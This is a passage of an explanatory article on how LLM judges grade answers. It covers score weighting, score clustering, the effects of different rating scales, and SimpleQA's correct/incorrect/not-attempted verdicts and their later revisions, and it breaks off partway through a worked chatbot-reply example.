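Weighting helped three of these judges by 4 to 6 points and hurt the three Qwen models by 5 to 18. A seventh judge, Prometheus-v2, produced no usable weighted scores because it didn't follow the instruction to print only a number. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of weighting, because the prompt for the printed scores let the judge write feedback first.

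Girrbach and colleagues attribute the Qwen results to badly calibrated probabilities, but the cause may be how the models write numbers. Qwen models write one digit at a time, so a 10 begins with the token "1", and a program that reads only the next token could count the probability of a 10 as the probability of a 1. Llama 3 and Phi-4 have a single token for 10. Two other results fit this explanation. The same Qwen models did well when the token that mattered was "yes". When the researchers had judges rank answers from 22 models, the weighted scores of Qwen3 14B correlated negatively (−0.15) with the reference ranking.

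Even where weighting works, it mainly breaks ties. The weighted scores of Llama and Selene-1 still covered only a small range, and their correlation with ratings by people and GPT-4 hardly changed (0.60 against 0.61 for Llama, 0.64 against 0.63 for Selene-1). Weighting also helps less when a judge reasons before it scores, because the reasoning often determines the score, leaving one token with nearly all the probability.

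Some companies don't reveal token probabilities. Stureborg and colleagues couldn't get them for GPT-4, so they averaged ten sampled scores instead. This raised the correlation with experts from 0.339 to 0.397 on the five-point scale, but lowered it from 0.428 to 0.389 on the ten-point scale. More broadly, though, Liu, James and colleagues (2026) found in *JudgeMoE* that scores based on the whole distribution usually beat a single printed score.

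### Why the scores bunch together

Girrbach and colleagues suggest that judges are generous because most answers look good when there is nothing to compare them with. Rilke and Sliwka tested the effect of comparison by having GPT-5-mini rate three or five chief executives in one prompt. The ratings spread out more but also became more generous. Even when the model rated groups of five on the scale of fifths, it put only 0.8% of executives on the lowest level.

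Comparison worked much better for job applications than for executives. GPT-5-mini first wrote applications for three entry-level jobs, each at one of five assigned levels of quality, and then rated them without being told the assigned levels. When it rated them one at a time on the named levels, it mostly gave the worst applications a 2 or a 3. When it rated them in groups of five on the scale of fifths, it placed about 20% on each level. Grouping also cut the average error on the named levels from 0.75 of a level to 0.51. Comparison probably worked better here because the prompt contained the applications themselves, whereas it gave only the executives' names. But the same model wrote and rated the applications, which may have made the differences easier for it to detect.

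Scores may also bunch because the prompt leaves its levels undefined, as MT-Bench's does, but Girrbach and colleagues defined every level and their scores still bunched. They defined a 7 as "strong", an 8 as "very good" and a 9 as "excellent", so the judge still had to decide where one level ends and the next begins. (Their published ten-point prompt also includes an instruction to give a number from 1 to 5, presumably a copying error, since the scores went well above 5.)

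In the typing experiment, a more usable definition of the levels spread the ratings more evenly. GPT-5-mini saw how many of ten images a worker had typed correctly on one page, along with the average and spread for all workers. With named levels, it rated 56.5% of the workers "Meets Expectations", because the prompt didn't define what was expected. With a scale of fifths, it put between 15.8% and 22.3% of the workers in each level, even though it rated them one at a time, because it could work out from the numbers whether a worker was in the top fifth. When there are no such numbers, written rules for borderline cases, like those for the SimpleQA benchmark's named verdicts, serve a similar purpose.

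Scored examples also help, though less evenly. When Zhang and colleagues added 30 scored clock drawings to the prompt, GPT-5 correctly scored 52% of the drawings that deserved a 5, up from 22%. For those that deserved a 0, the share rose only from 35% to 41%.

A third explanation is that models favour certain number tokens whatever they are grading. The peaks at 90 and 95 suggest this. *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (2026) tested the idea by estimating each model's bias towards particular numbers and correcting its scores for it. On one task, the human scores were most often 4, the maximum, while most of the model judges gave most answers a 3. The models had only a low bias towards 3, and the correction made a 3 even more likely, so a favoured token can't explain that cluster.

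Rilke and Sliwka think the habits come from human writing, in which people rarely give very low ratings, especially to business leaders. GPT-5-mini's ratings of the chief executives look much like those that people give managers, but this doesn't show where the model learned the habit, and no experiment here varied the training text. The resemblance is also incomplete. When a rating determined a typing worker's bonus, human raters gave about 10 points more on a scale from 0 to 100, while GPT-5-mini's ratings didn't change.

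In *Exploring the Effects of Alignment on Numerical Bias in Large Language Models*, Sato, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared four small models before and after the later stage of training that teaches a model to follow instructions and give answers people like. The models rated translations and grammar corrections from 0 to 9. After this training, their scores clustered around 8, even though the distribution of human scores varied between data sets.

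The researchers measured this with kurtosis, which is higher when scores are more sharply concentrated. Kurtosis rose in all 12 comparisons for grammar correction but in only 15 of 28 for translation, so the effect is less general than the paper's conclusion implies. Some of the earlier variety in scores was noise, because models without this training follow instructions poorly. The trained model's scores correlated better with human ratings in 32 of the 40 comparisons, despite clustering around 8.

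## What changes when the rating scale changes

Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether judges grade better with fewer levels. In one, model judges matched people best on a scale from 0 to 5, while in another they did slightly better on scales with 100 steps. The tasks and the measures of agreement differed, and most of the effects were small. Changing the scale still changes many individual scores, so a developer can't simply convert scores from one scale to another and compare them.

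### Scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100

In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had twelve graduate students and six models each rate the same 150 items on all three scales. The items came from six benchmarks, 25 from each. The students used the different scales in sessions about a week or more apart, to make them less likely to remember their earlier ratings.

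The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation (ICC), which compares how much scores differ between items with how much raters differ on the same item. It is close to 1 when nearly all the variation comes from the items. The version they used also falls when one rater is consistently more generous than another, a difference that doesn't affect an ordinary correlation. Suppose people give three answers a 2, a 3 and a 4, and a judge gives them a 3, a 4 and a 5. The ordinary correlation is 1, but the ICC is 0.67.

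The ICC between the average of the twelve people and the average of the six judges was 0.853 on the scale from 0 to 5, 0.805 on 0 to 10 and 0.840 on 0 to 100. A developer who uses a single judge should expect a lower ICC, since the best one, GPT-4o, reached 0.816, 0.760 and 0.810 on the same three scales. Two of the six judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a small Mistral model, had their highest ICC on the scale from 0 to 100.

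The type of task mattered far more than the scale:

| Task (benchmark) | 0 to 5 | 0 to 10 | 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of two sentences (STS-B) | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |
| Toxicity of a text (ToxiGen) | 0.862 | 0.832 | 0.834 |
| Moral choices (MoralChoice) | 0.891 | 0.843 | 0.857 |
| News summaries (SummEval) | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| Truthfulness of an answer (TruthfulQA) | 0.565 | 0.404 | 0.476 |
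| Chatbot answers (MT-Bench) | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |

On MT-Bench, the 0-to-10 scale ranked first instead of last. This could easily be chance, because each benchmark had only 25 items, and with so few, the 95% confidence interval for an ICC of about 0.5 would run from roughly 0.15 to 0.75.

Despite the low ICC figures for MT-Bench, the judges' scores were close to people's. On the scale from 0 to 5, the average gap was 8.5% of the scale, smaller than the 10.2% for sentence similarity. The ICC is low when items get similar scores, because even small disagreements are then large compared with the differences between items. A judge can therefore score every chatbot answer much as people do and still be poor at picking out the better ones.

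The judges also disagreed with one another on these answers. The ICC for the average of the six judges was 0.632 on MT-Bench, compared with 0.899 for the twelve people. Averaging more raters raises the ICC, but six people would still have reached about 0.82.

Li, Zhao and colleagues allowed fractions on every scale, so their experiment varied the range of the numbers rather than the number of categories. It therefore can't show whether six levels are better than eleven. Their MT-Bench prompt for the 0 to 5 scale accepted one decimal place, which gives 51 possible scores, and divided the scale into five named bands, from "Poor" to "Excellent".

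The weak result for 0 to 10 may also partly reflect a few of the human raters. Agreement among the six men fell from 0.904 on the 0 to 5 scale to 0.836 on 0 to 10, while agreement among the six women hardly changed (0.933 and 0.932). Random variation in the model judges also makes the result less certain. When the researchers reran Llama 3.3 70B at four temperatures, its agreement with people on the 0 to 10 scale ranged from 0.694 to 0.753, a wider spread than the gap between the best and worst scales in the main result.

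Stureborg and colleagues had earlier tested GPT-4 on news summaries and found the opposite, with a 1 to 10 scale doing better than either 1 to 5 or 1 to 100. They used a single judge and a rank correlation, which doesn't measure how generous a judge is. Both results may be correct, because a scale could help a judge rank summaries correctly while making its scores too high or too low.

### Rating the tone of a single sentence

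Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested ten recent models on simpler material. The judges rated the sentiment of 501 short texts and the toxicity of 521, on four scales and with three levels of prompt detail. The researchers converted all the scores to a scale from 1 to 7 and compared them with the average human rating. The errors below are in points on that scale:

| Scale | Average error, sentiment | Average error, toxicity | Average bias, toxicity |
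|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 0.41 | 0.61 | 0.13 |
| −3 to 3 | 0.42 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| 0 to 1, with two decimals | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.10 |
| 0 to 100 | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.11 |

Bias here is how far a judge rates too high or too low on average. The average error is larger because it also counts mistakes in opposite directions, which cancel out in the bias.

Across both tasks, the two finer scales had an average error of 0.44 points, compared with 0.55 for the two coarser ones. Rounding could account for most of this advantage. The average of ten people's ratings might be 4.6, which a judge limited to whole numbers can't give. On the 0 to 100 scale, the error was 0.33 for sentiment and 0.54 for toxicity. If errors follow a bell curve, rounding alone would raise these to about 0.40 and 0.59 on the 1 to 7 scale, close to the actual errors of 0.41 and 0.61. So the finer scales probably recorded the judges'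 judgments more precisely without improving the judgments themselves.

The scale from −3 to 3 caused a different problem. Judges using it rated toxicity 0.31 points too high on average, probably because 0 suggests "neutral". A harmless sentence about the weather should get a −3, but a judge may well give it a 0. On the scale from 1 to 7, that 0 corresponds to a 4, which the human raters' instructions defined as "moderately toxic". Making this mistake on one sentence in ten would be enough to raise the average by 0.3 points. For sentiment, which does have a neutral midpoint, the scale from −3 to 3 did about as well as the scale from 1 to 7.

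Longer prompts reduced the problem by explaining what the scores meant. Across all four scales, the average toxicity error fell from 0.68 points with the shortest prompt to 0.50 with the longest, while the average sentiment error fell only from 0.39 to 0.36. The longer prompts also included example sentences with scores based on human ratings, which showed how strict the human raters had been.

The scale also affected which judge looked best. For sentiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked in the top three on the seven-point scales but between eighth and tenth when scoring from 0 to 100. Averaging the scores of three different models reduced the average deviation from human ratings more than any choice among the ordinary scales did, by 35% for toxicity and 37% for sentiment.

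These results may not carry over to long answers. Sentiment is a single property, the evidence for it fits in one or two sentences, and people largely agree about it (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.86). To grade a page of medical advice, a judge has to notice a wrong dose in the fourth paragraph and decide how much it matters when the rest is clear and accurate. A finer scale can record that decision more precisely, but it doesn't help the judge find or weigh the mistake.

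### Judges prefer round numbers

Kim and colleagues kept the answers, the judge and the grading criteria the same and changed only the range of numbers. In the main experiment, GPT-5-mini answered questions from six benchmarks and graded its own answers on 13 scales. The researchers converted the scores to a range from 0 to 100 and compared each one with the same answer's score on the scale from 0 to 5.

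Across the other twelve scales, 14.2% of scores moved by more than 10 points and 5.7% by more than 20. Rounding can't explain this, because whole numbers on a scale from 0 to 5 are 20 points apart after conversion, so rounding to the nearest one moves a score by at most 10 points. Some of the movement could be ordinary variation between runs.

Scores moved more when there was no single correct answer to check. Kim and colleagues added two benchmarks of open-ended tasks and found that, on average, 19.9% of scores moved by more than 10 points on open-ended tasks and instruction-following, compared with 11.8% on maths, science and coding. Arena-Hard was the exception among the open-ended benchmarks, at 9.9%. GPT-5-mini's average score there on the scale from 0 to 5 was equivalent to 97.4 out of 100, so most answers probably already had the top score.

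Several of the 13 scales were deliberately odd, and further tests used stranger ones. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, GPT-5-mini gave a 7.0 in 58.5% of cases. This was apparently equivalent to a very good score, since the model had given most of the same answers a 5 out of 5. But 7.0 is four fifths of the way from 6.2 to 7.2, so it became an 80 after conversion.

Telling the judge to give the maximum score to any fully correct or excellent answer made its scores more stable. On a set of maths problems, the share of scores that moved by more than 10 points fell from 64.8% to 3.2%. On Arena-Hard it fell only from 97.1% to 71.6%, because the prompt didn't define "excellent" and GPT-5-mini still had to judge how good an answer had to be. A scale from 6.2 to 7.2 is unrealistic, but many prompts for ordinary scales also leave the top score undefined.

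Stronger judges generally adapted better. On a scale from 0.74 to 1.48, 12.7% of GPT-5.4's scores moved by more than 10 points, compared with 99.1% for Llama 3.1 8B. Kim and colleagues didn't collect human ratings, so their main experiment shows that scores moved but not which scale gave better ones.

### Agreement rises when there are fewer choices

Before settling on a rubric for *PersistBench*, Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) had three judges grade 30 samples with rubrics of five to ten levels. The benchmark tests whether chatbots misuse what they remember about a user, for example by bringing someone's school years into a medical question.

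All three judges gave the same score in 40.0% of cases with five levels, 34.5% with six and 33.3% with seven. With eight, nine and ten levels, the figures were 10.0%, 6.7% and 13.3%. Pulipaka and colleagues chose a five-level scale.

The drop in exact agreement after seven levels is large, but this measure always favours short scales. Three judges who picked scores at random would all agree 4% of the time with five levels and 1% of the time with ten. The spread of the actual judges' scores, adjusted for the length of the scale, differed less, at 0.073 for five levels and 0.088 for ten. The test also measured only whether the judges agreed with one another, not whether their scores were correct.

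For a separate task, which tested whether a chatbot used relevant memories, the researchers chose three named levels after finding in a pilot that finer distinctions were hard to validate: "Failure", "Partial Success" and "Success". The judge they selected, Kimi K2 Thinking, matched the median human rater's score on 80% of 40 samples for this task and 56% of 50 samples for one of the tasks with five levels.

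A version of Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and here gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.62 for the three named levels and 0.69 for the five, although exact agreement was much higher with three. The tasks were different, so this doesn't show that five levels are better, but it shows how a shorter scale can raise exact agreement without making the judge more accurate.

People can also find five levels too many. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), which describes a family of language models, used a written description for every score. While writing the descriptions, the developers found that even human experts struggled to tell five levels apart for some criteria, so they switched to two. They cited research suggesting that judges may match people better when the levels have no descriptions, but kept the descriptions because they wanted to know what each score meant.

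### Changing the order and names of the levels

In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) kept five levels with the same written descriptions and changed how the prompt presented them. They listed the levels from 5 down to 1 or in random order, or replaced the digits with letter grades (E to A) or Roman numerals. All judges ran at temperature 0, so random sampling should explain little of the difference in scores.

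The table gives the results for two of the five judges on 2,780 answers with human scores. GPT-4o matched people best with the unchanged prompt, and Qwen3 8B was the smallest model:

| Change to the prompt | GPT-4o: scores that changed | GPT-4o: correlation with people | Qwen3 8B: scores that changed | Qwen3 8B: correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.567 | – | 0.509 |
| Levels listed from 5 to 1 | 23.6% | 0.584 | 46.2% | 0.522 |
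| Levels in random order | 22.6% | 0.595 | 34.9% | 0.483 |
| Letter grades | 18.2% | 0.563 | 30.5% | 0.484 |
| Roman numerals | 16.5% | 0.575 | 33.0% | 0.481 |

Switching to letters changed nearly one in five of GPT-4o's scores but hardly affected their correlation with people's scores. The scores that changed moved by an average of about 1.2 points, so most were probably borderline cases. This matters little for an average over many answers, but more to a developer who rejects every answer scored below 4, since many answers would pass with one prompt and fail with the other.

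Li, Dou and colleagues recommend trying unconventional formats such as letters or a descending order, but the gains were small and depended on the judge. Letters raised DeepSeek-V3's correlation from 0.534 to 0.541 and lowered GPT-4o's by about as much. Adding a reference answer labelled as a 5 had a larger effect. It changed 45.5% of GPT-4o's scores, and the new scores matched people's better.

### Named verdicts compared with numbers

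A letter grade, like a number, only marks a position on a scale, while a named verdict such as "incorrect" has a meaning of its own. The ideal test would have the same judges grade the same answers with numbers and with named verdicts, then compare both sets of grades with human labels. None of the experiments above did this. Vaugrante and Hagendorff also tested true-or-false verdicts, but on different items.

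The closest comparison comes from search, where *Beyond Yes and No* (2023) has a model rate how relevant a document is to a query, either with labels such as "Somewhat Relevant" or on a scale from 0 to 4. The method uses the probability of each label to rank the documents, so the results measure whether the order is right, not whether the model would print the right label. The paper also says that the order of named labels can be ambiguous, which is a reason to prefer numbers. For example, it may be unclear whether "fair" is better than "adequate", but 3 is clearly more than 2.

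Arguments for labels usually start from the failures of numeric scores. In an article for the evaluation company Arize AI, Jolley described a test in which GPT-4 and two other models rated the share of misspelled words in a text from 0 to 10. A 10 meant that every word was misspelled, but GPT-4 gave a 10 to every text with at least 10% of its words misspelled. Jolley recommends against numeric scores and calls categories promising, but didn't test categories. Estimating a percentage is also a different skill from judging an answer, and a model that can't count misspellings might choose the wrong category too.

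The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work by Mallinar and colleagues, who split broad ratings into detailed yes-or-no criteria and found that raters agreed more. This changed the scale but also made the questions more specific, so the yes-or-no labels may not be the reason agreement rose.

Adding a third label seems to reduce consistency only slightly when its definition is clear. *SLR-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that design software specifications, collected nine model verdicts on each of 39,698 pairs of a response and a criterion. With two labels, "satisfied" and "not satisfied", two verdicts on the same pair agreed 94.08% of the time on average. Agreement was 92.28% when the count also separated responses that contradicted a criterion from those that merely failed to meet it, which lets a developer tell mistakes from omissions. Agreement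 corrected for chance fell from 0.836 to 0.819.

The case for named verdicts is mostly indirect. Defined verdicts are easier to check and count than scores, but these experiments don't show that a judge is more accurate when it returns a word instead of a number.

### What is lost when ten levels become three

Suppose a developer replaces a 1-to-10 scale with three labels: "poor" for 1 to 3, "acceptable" for 4 to 7 and "good" for 8 to 10. The table shows three cases in which a new version of a chatbot answers the same four questions. In each case, the average score rises by one point.

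| Old scores | New scores | Average | Change in the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 8, 9, 9 | 9, 9, 10, 10 | 8.5 to 9.5 | None: all four stay "good" |
| 7, 7, 7, 7 | 8, 8, 8, 8 | 7 to 8 | All four go from "acceptable" to "good" |
| 2, 6, 9, 9 | 6, 6, 9, 9 | 6.5 to 7.5 | One goes from "poor" to "acceptable" |

In the first case, the labels hide an improvement in every answer. This is a loss if the judge can reliably tell an 8 from a 9, but if it gives 8s and 9s at random to answers of the same quality, the labels only remove noise. In the second case, the labels make a one-point change look large because it crosses a boundary between labels.

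In the third case, the judge uses only three scores, 2, 6 and 9, and each has its own label, so anyone can work out the score from the label. Something similar happened in the Thai bar exam study, where Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 15 answers only two different scores. The labels are clearer here because they show that one bad answer improved, while the average makes it look as if the answers improved in general.

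A developer can keep the detailed scores and merge them later, as Pulipaka and colleagues did. Their judge gave a score from 1 to 5, and they counted a 3 or higher as a failure. A disagreement between a 4 and a 5 therefore didn't affect whether the chatbot failed, but one between a 2 and a 3 did.

The rule for merging levels can matter as much as their number. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) tests how well judges grade AI agents' use of software tools, with verdicts of 0, 0.5 and 1. The researchers reduced these to two levels by changing every 0.5 to whichever verdict matched the automatic check that served as the correct answer. Judges that often gave a 0.5 when unsure therefore got credit for verdicts they never gave, and the new ranking of judges was almost unrelated to the old one (rank correlation 0.03). Pulipaka and colleagues avoided this problem on their three-level task by always counting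 a partial success as a failure.

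## SimpleQA: grading answers as correct, incorrect or not attempted

SimpleQA is a set of 4,326 short factual questions that OpenAI released in 2024, along with a prompt for a model judge to grade each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Other developers have since adapted the prompt for their own benchmarks, and their changes show where the boundaries between the verdicts were unclear.

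SimpleQA's questions are narrow so that the answers are easy to grade. The dataset includes a question only if two people independently found the same answer (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024, *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*). Question writers also had to make sure each question had only one right answer. For example, they couldn't ask where Barack and Michelle Obama met, because "Chicago" and the name of a law firm would both be right, so they had to ask for the city or the company.

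### The three verdicts

The judge, a version of ChatGPT, receives the question, the reference answer and the model's answer. Wei and colleagues illustrate the verdicts by asking which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 men's World Cup. The reference answer is Wout Weghorst.

| Verdict | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Fully contains the reference answer and doesn't contradict it | "Wout Weghorst" |
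| Incorrect | Contradicts the reference answer in any way, even with a hedge | "Virgil van Dijk and Wout Weghorst" |
| Not attempted | Doesn't fully give the reference answer and doesn't contradict it | "I don't know the answer to that question" |

SimpleQA grades an answer by checking whether it contains the reference answer and whether it contradicts it. Any contradiction makes the answer incorrect. Without one, an answer that contains the full reference answer is correct, and any other answer is "not attempted". In principle, every possible answer gets exactly one verdict.

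Most of the prompt is examples. It gives the judge thirteen answers to a question about the names of Barack Obama's children. Three are correct, six are incorrect and four are not attempted, and each group is followed by reasons for the grade. The prompt then gives rules for special cases, followed by the new answer to grade. The judge must return only the letter A, B or C, so a program can count the grades without interpreting any text.

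Hedging doesn't change the verdict. An answer that names Malia and Sasha but adds that someone should double-check is graded correct, and one that suggests Betsy and Olivia is graded incorrect, even though it ends by asking whether that is right. An answer that offers three possible pairs of names is also graded incorrect, even if one pair is right, so a model can't gain by listing every possibility.

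The examples don't always follow the definitions. The answer "Malia" leaves out Sasha but contradicts nothing, so under the definitions it should be "not attempted". But the prompt lists it as incorrect, presumably because it implies that the Obamas have only one child. A developer who copied the definitions without the examples could easily get a different verdict.

A numeric answer must match the reference to its last significant figure. If the reference is 120k, then 115k and 124k are correct because they round to 120k, while 113k is incorrect. "Around 100k" counts as not attempted because it neither confirms nor contradicts the reference. Another example in the prompt, meant to show that an answer may leave out the unit, breaks the significant-figure rule by accepting "1.75" for a height of 1.73 m.

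Wei and colleagues checked the judge's accuracy informally by reading 300 graded answers, 100 for each verdict, and disagreed with two of the grades. In a separate check of the questions, a third person answered 1,000 of them, and the judge marked 56 of the answers incorrect. The researchers read those 56 and found that 15 were right.

Those 15 mistakes are 1.5% of the 1,000 answers but 27% of the "incorrect" verdicts, because the person got so few questions wrong. The same would happen with a very good model, since the judge's mistakes make up a larger share of the errors it reports as real errors become rarer. A developer therefore needs to correct the counts for the judge's mistakes.

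### Turning the counts into a score

Let c be the number of correct answers, i the number of incorrect ones and n the number not attempted. SimpleQA has two basic measures:

overall correct = c/(c + i + n)

correct given attempted = c/(c + i).

A model that guesses at everything does as well as it can on the first measure. A model that answers only when it is certain does well on the second, even if it answers very little. Wei and colleagues combine the two in an F-score, which is their harmonic mean:

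F = 2c/(2c + 2i + n).

The table compares two pairs of models, the first from Wei and colleagues and the second from OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025). The last column shows the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones.

| Model | Correct | Not attempted | Incorrect | F-score | Correct minus incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 1.0% | 60.8% | 38.4% | −22.6 |
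| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9% | 35.0% | 36.1% | 35.0% | −7.2 |
| o4-mini | 24% | 1% | 75% | 24% | −51 |
| GPT-5 Thinking Mini | 22% | 52% | 26% | 30% | −4 |

o4-mini answered a slightly larger share of questions correctly than GPT-5 Thinking Mini, but it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. A judge with only two verdicts, "correct" and "not correct", would have hidden this difference. It would have marked 76% of o4-mini's answers and 78% of GPT-5 Thinking Mini's as "not correct", whether the model gave a false date or said "I don't know".

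OpenAI argues that scores based only on correct answers teach models to guess. A model that doesn't know someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right if it names a random day, and no chance if it says it doesn't know.

The F-score reduces this incentive but doesn't remove it. Wei and colleagues show that a model can always raise its expected F-score by guessing when it is more than 50% sure. The real threshold is lower. When a model guesses at a question that it would otherwise have left, the bottom of the fraction grows by 1 whether the guess is right or wrong, and the top grows by 2 if it is right. If q is the probability of being right, the guess pays on average when

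q > c/(2c + 2i + n) = F/2.

With an F-score of 35%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet would gain from any guess with more than a 17.5% chance of being right.

Wei and colleagues also suggest a score that gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for no attempt and −p for an incorrect one. Guessing then raises the expected score only if the chance of being correct is greater than p/(1 + p), which is 50% when p is 1 and 90% when p is 9. The developer has to choose p, and the ranking of models can depend on it. GPT-4o scores higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet only if p is less than about 0.38. The developer of a quiz app and a pharmacy might reasonably set different penalties for wrong answers, and so choose different models from the same counts.

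*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) set p, the penalty for a wrong answer, to 1 on a benchmark of 6,000 specialist questions, and told the models that admitting ignorance was better than answering wrongly. Only three of 36 models scored above zero. A model that refused every question would have scored zero and ranked fourth, so a penalty for errors can make an unhelpful model look good.

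The "not attempted" count also doesn't show whether a model declines the questions it would otherwise get wrong. On a later version of SimpleQA, Claude Opus 4 declined 64.5% of the questions but answered only 54.1% of the rest correctly.

### How later versions moved the boundaries

In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) cut the benchmark to 1,000 questions, removing duplicates and correcting faulty references. To find answers that were hard for the judge to grade, they also had it grade each answer ten times at a very high temperature (2.0), then read the answers on which the ten verdicts differed most.

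Four kinds of answer stood out. Some were right but added information or corrected the question, and some gave a number close to the reference, such as 180 stars an hour instead of 200. Others claimed that the information didn't exist or was hard to find, or politely avoided the question. One of these took four sentences to say that a television series never states how long a character had worked in his department.

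Haas and colleagues then changed the prompt so that the judge grades only the part of an answer that directly addresses the question, and they added more examples of evasive answers. An answer that lists several candidates without settling on one still earns no credit, but it now counts as not attempted rather than incorrect.

They also replaced the rounding rule with an accepted range for each numeric question. Counts up to 50 usually need an exact match, medium-sized quantities are allowed about 1% either way, and very large ones about 5%. For a question about the number of UN volunteers in 2019, the reference answer is 8,282 and the accepted range is 8,199 to 8,365, so an answer of 8,333 changed from incorrect to correct. With the model and questions unchanged, adding the ranges raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score from 56.5% to 58.4%.

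The ranges also fixed the faulty height example, which now has a range of 1.72 to 1.74 m and an answer of 1.74. AA-Omniscience, published two months later, still has the old version, which accepts "1.75" for 1.73 m.

Jackson and colleagues added a fourth verdict, "partial answer", for answers that are accurate and nearly complete but have the wrong level of detail. This verdict overlaps with the others. "100.2 million" is correct under the rounding rule when the reference is 100 million, but "28.1 million" is only partial when the reference is 28 million, because it gives more detail than the question needs. Answering "1.5" for software version 1.5.0 is incorrect because it is incomplete, although "partial answer" seems to describe it well.

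Other evidence suggests that such middle verdicts are the hardest to apply consistently. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) adapted SimpleQA's prompt and added the labels "partially" and "other". Its judges built on Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 agreed on 98.2% of 4,160 answers. In most of their disagreements, Gemini had chosen one of the two added labels and GPT-5 had given a definite verdict. The paper left both labels out of its main analysis.

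*SleuthBench* (2026), which tests whether models can find hidden patterns in tables, defines "partial" more concretely. A partial answer contains a correct component but doesn't fully answer the question, for example by naming the right column but giving the wrong value. A bare number that is more than 5% off is incorrect. Two other prompts keep the original three verdicts but define them differently. The short prompt in *Cortex* (2026) has no worked examples and counts every incomplete answer as incorrect. In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026), the judge ignores any hedging and treats even a random guess as an attempt.

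| Grader | Verdicts | Incomplete answer with nothing false in it | Number slightly off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | Correct, incorrect, not attempted | Incorrect ("Malia"), but not attempted if the answer admits the gap | Correct if it rounds to the reference |
| Haas and colleagues | The same three | Incorrect, but not attempted if the answer admits the gap | Correct within the question's range |
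| Jackson and colleagues | The same three, plus partial answer | Partial or incorrect, depending on the example | Correct if it rounds to the reference, but sometimes partial |
| *Cortex* | The same three | Incorrect | No rule |
| *SleuthBench* | Correct, partial, incorrect | Partial | Correct within 5% |

A reader therefore can't compare two "incorrect" rates without comparing the prompts behind them. The score for a partial answer also varies. In *SleuthBench*'s accuracy figures, it scores zero, the same as a wrong answer. In the AA-Omniscience index, it also scores zero, but a wrong answer loses a point. In Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK's AI Security Institute, a developer can switch on partial credit, which is half a point by default, according to UK AISI's *Model Grading*.

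### Designing a list of verdicts

A developer writing a new list of verdicts can start from the action that will follow each one. Pakzad (2026), in *Categorical LLM-as-a-Judge Scores*, an announcement from the monitoring company Langfuse, gives the example of sorting customer-support replies into "resolved", "needs follow-up" and "escalate". The support team can tell from the label what to do next. The developer can usually merge verdicts that lead to the same action, and probably needs to split a verdict that leads to two different ones.

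Each definition should name something a person could point to in the answer. "Contradicts the reference answer" meets this standard because a judge can quote the contradiction, whereas a judge applying "mediocre" still has to guess where one level ends and the next begins.

The list should also give every answer exactly one verdict. SimpleQA does this by combining two yes-or-no questions. A developer can also put the verdicts in order and have the judge stop at the first that applies. Empty answers and crashes need a verdict too, though they are easy to overlook. *SleuthBench* counts both as incorrect, so its "incorrect" total mixes bad reasoning with failed runs. Langfuse lets a judge choose several labels for one answer, but the counts then no longer add up to the number of answers.

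Borderline cases need written rules, and Haas and colleagues' method is an easy way to find those cases. A developer can grade the same answers many times, read the ones whose verdicts vary most, and write a rule for each pattern. Applying the finished rules to the prompt's own examples is also worthwhile, and would have caught the 1.75 m mistake.

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a set of factuality benchmarks, added a fourth verdict, "unknown", to SimpleQA's three. It applies when the judge can't determine from the material it has whether an answer matches the reference, whereas "not attempted" means that the tested model gave no answer. The paper reports that adding "unknown" improved the judge's accuracy, but gives no figures.

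A developer should report how often the judge marks an answer as impossible to grade. If it does this for 10% of the answers and those are mostly the difficult ones, an average over the rest will be too high. The same problem arises when a program can't read the judge's output. UK AISI's software leaves such answers unscored and excludes them from the averages.

SimpleQA's judge returns only a letter, without reasons. Under UK AISI's default prompt, the judge reasons first and ends with a grade, and the software reads only the last grade in the output. The order matters because reasons written after the verdict can't affect it.

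The benefit of written reasons depends on the judge. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) compared judges that wrote an explanation before their verdict with judges that gave only a verdict. Without the explanation, most judges became less consistent on easy comparisons. On hard ones, weaker models often became much less consistent, while a few of the strongest stayed the same or improved slightly. The test measured consistency, so it doesn't show that the explanations made verdicts more accurate. Many current models reason privately before they answer, even if the prompt asks for a single letter.

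Finally, people should label a sample of answers without seeing the judge's verdicts, and the developer should compare their labels with the judge's. The sample needs enough answers for each verdict, including rare ones, and plenty of borderline cases. The developer can also change the order in which the prompt lists the verdicts. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that some judges favour the first option in a rubric and others the last. Averaging over a few random orders reduced this error for most models.

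### Separating a good answer from a great one

SimpleQA's verdicts work because each question has one right answer. Most requests to a chatbot have several acceptable answers, and a developer may want to know which of them are great. The following list is an untested illustration.

Suppose there are two versions of a chatbot's reply to a user who writes, "Our power was out for 30 hours. The freezer was half full and we kept it shut. Do I have to throw everything away?"

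Answer A: "Not necessarily. A closed freezer keeps food frozen for one to two days, so some of yours may be fine, but each item needs checking. You can refreeze anything that still has ice crystals in it. Meat, fish and cooked food that has been above 4 °C for more than two hours should be thrown out. Tasting food is never a safe way to check it."

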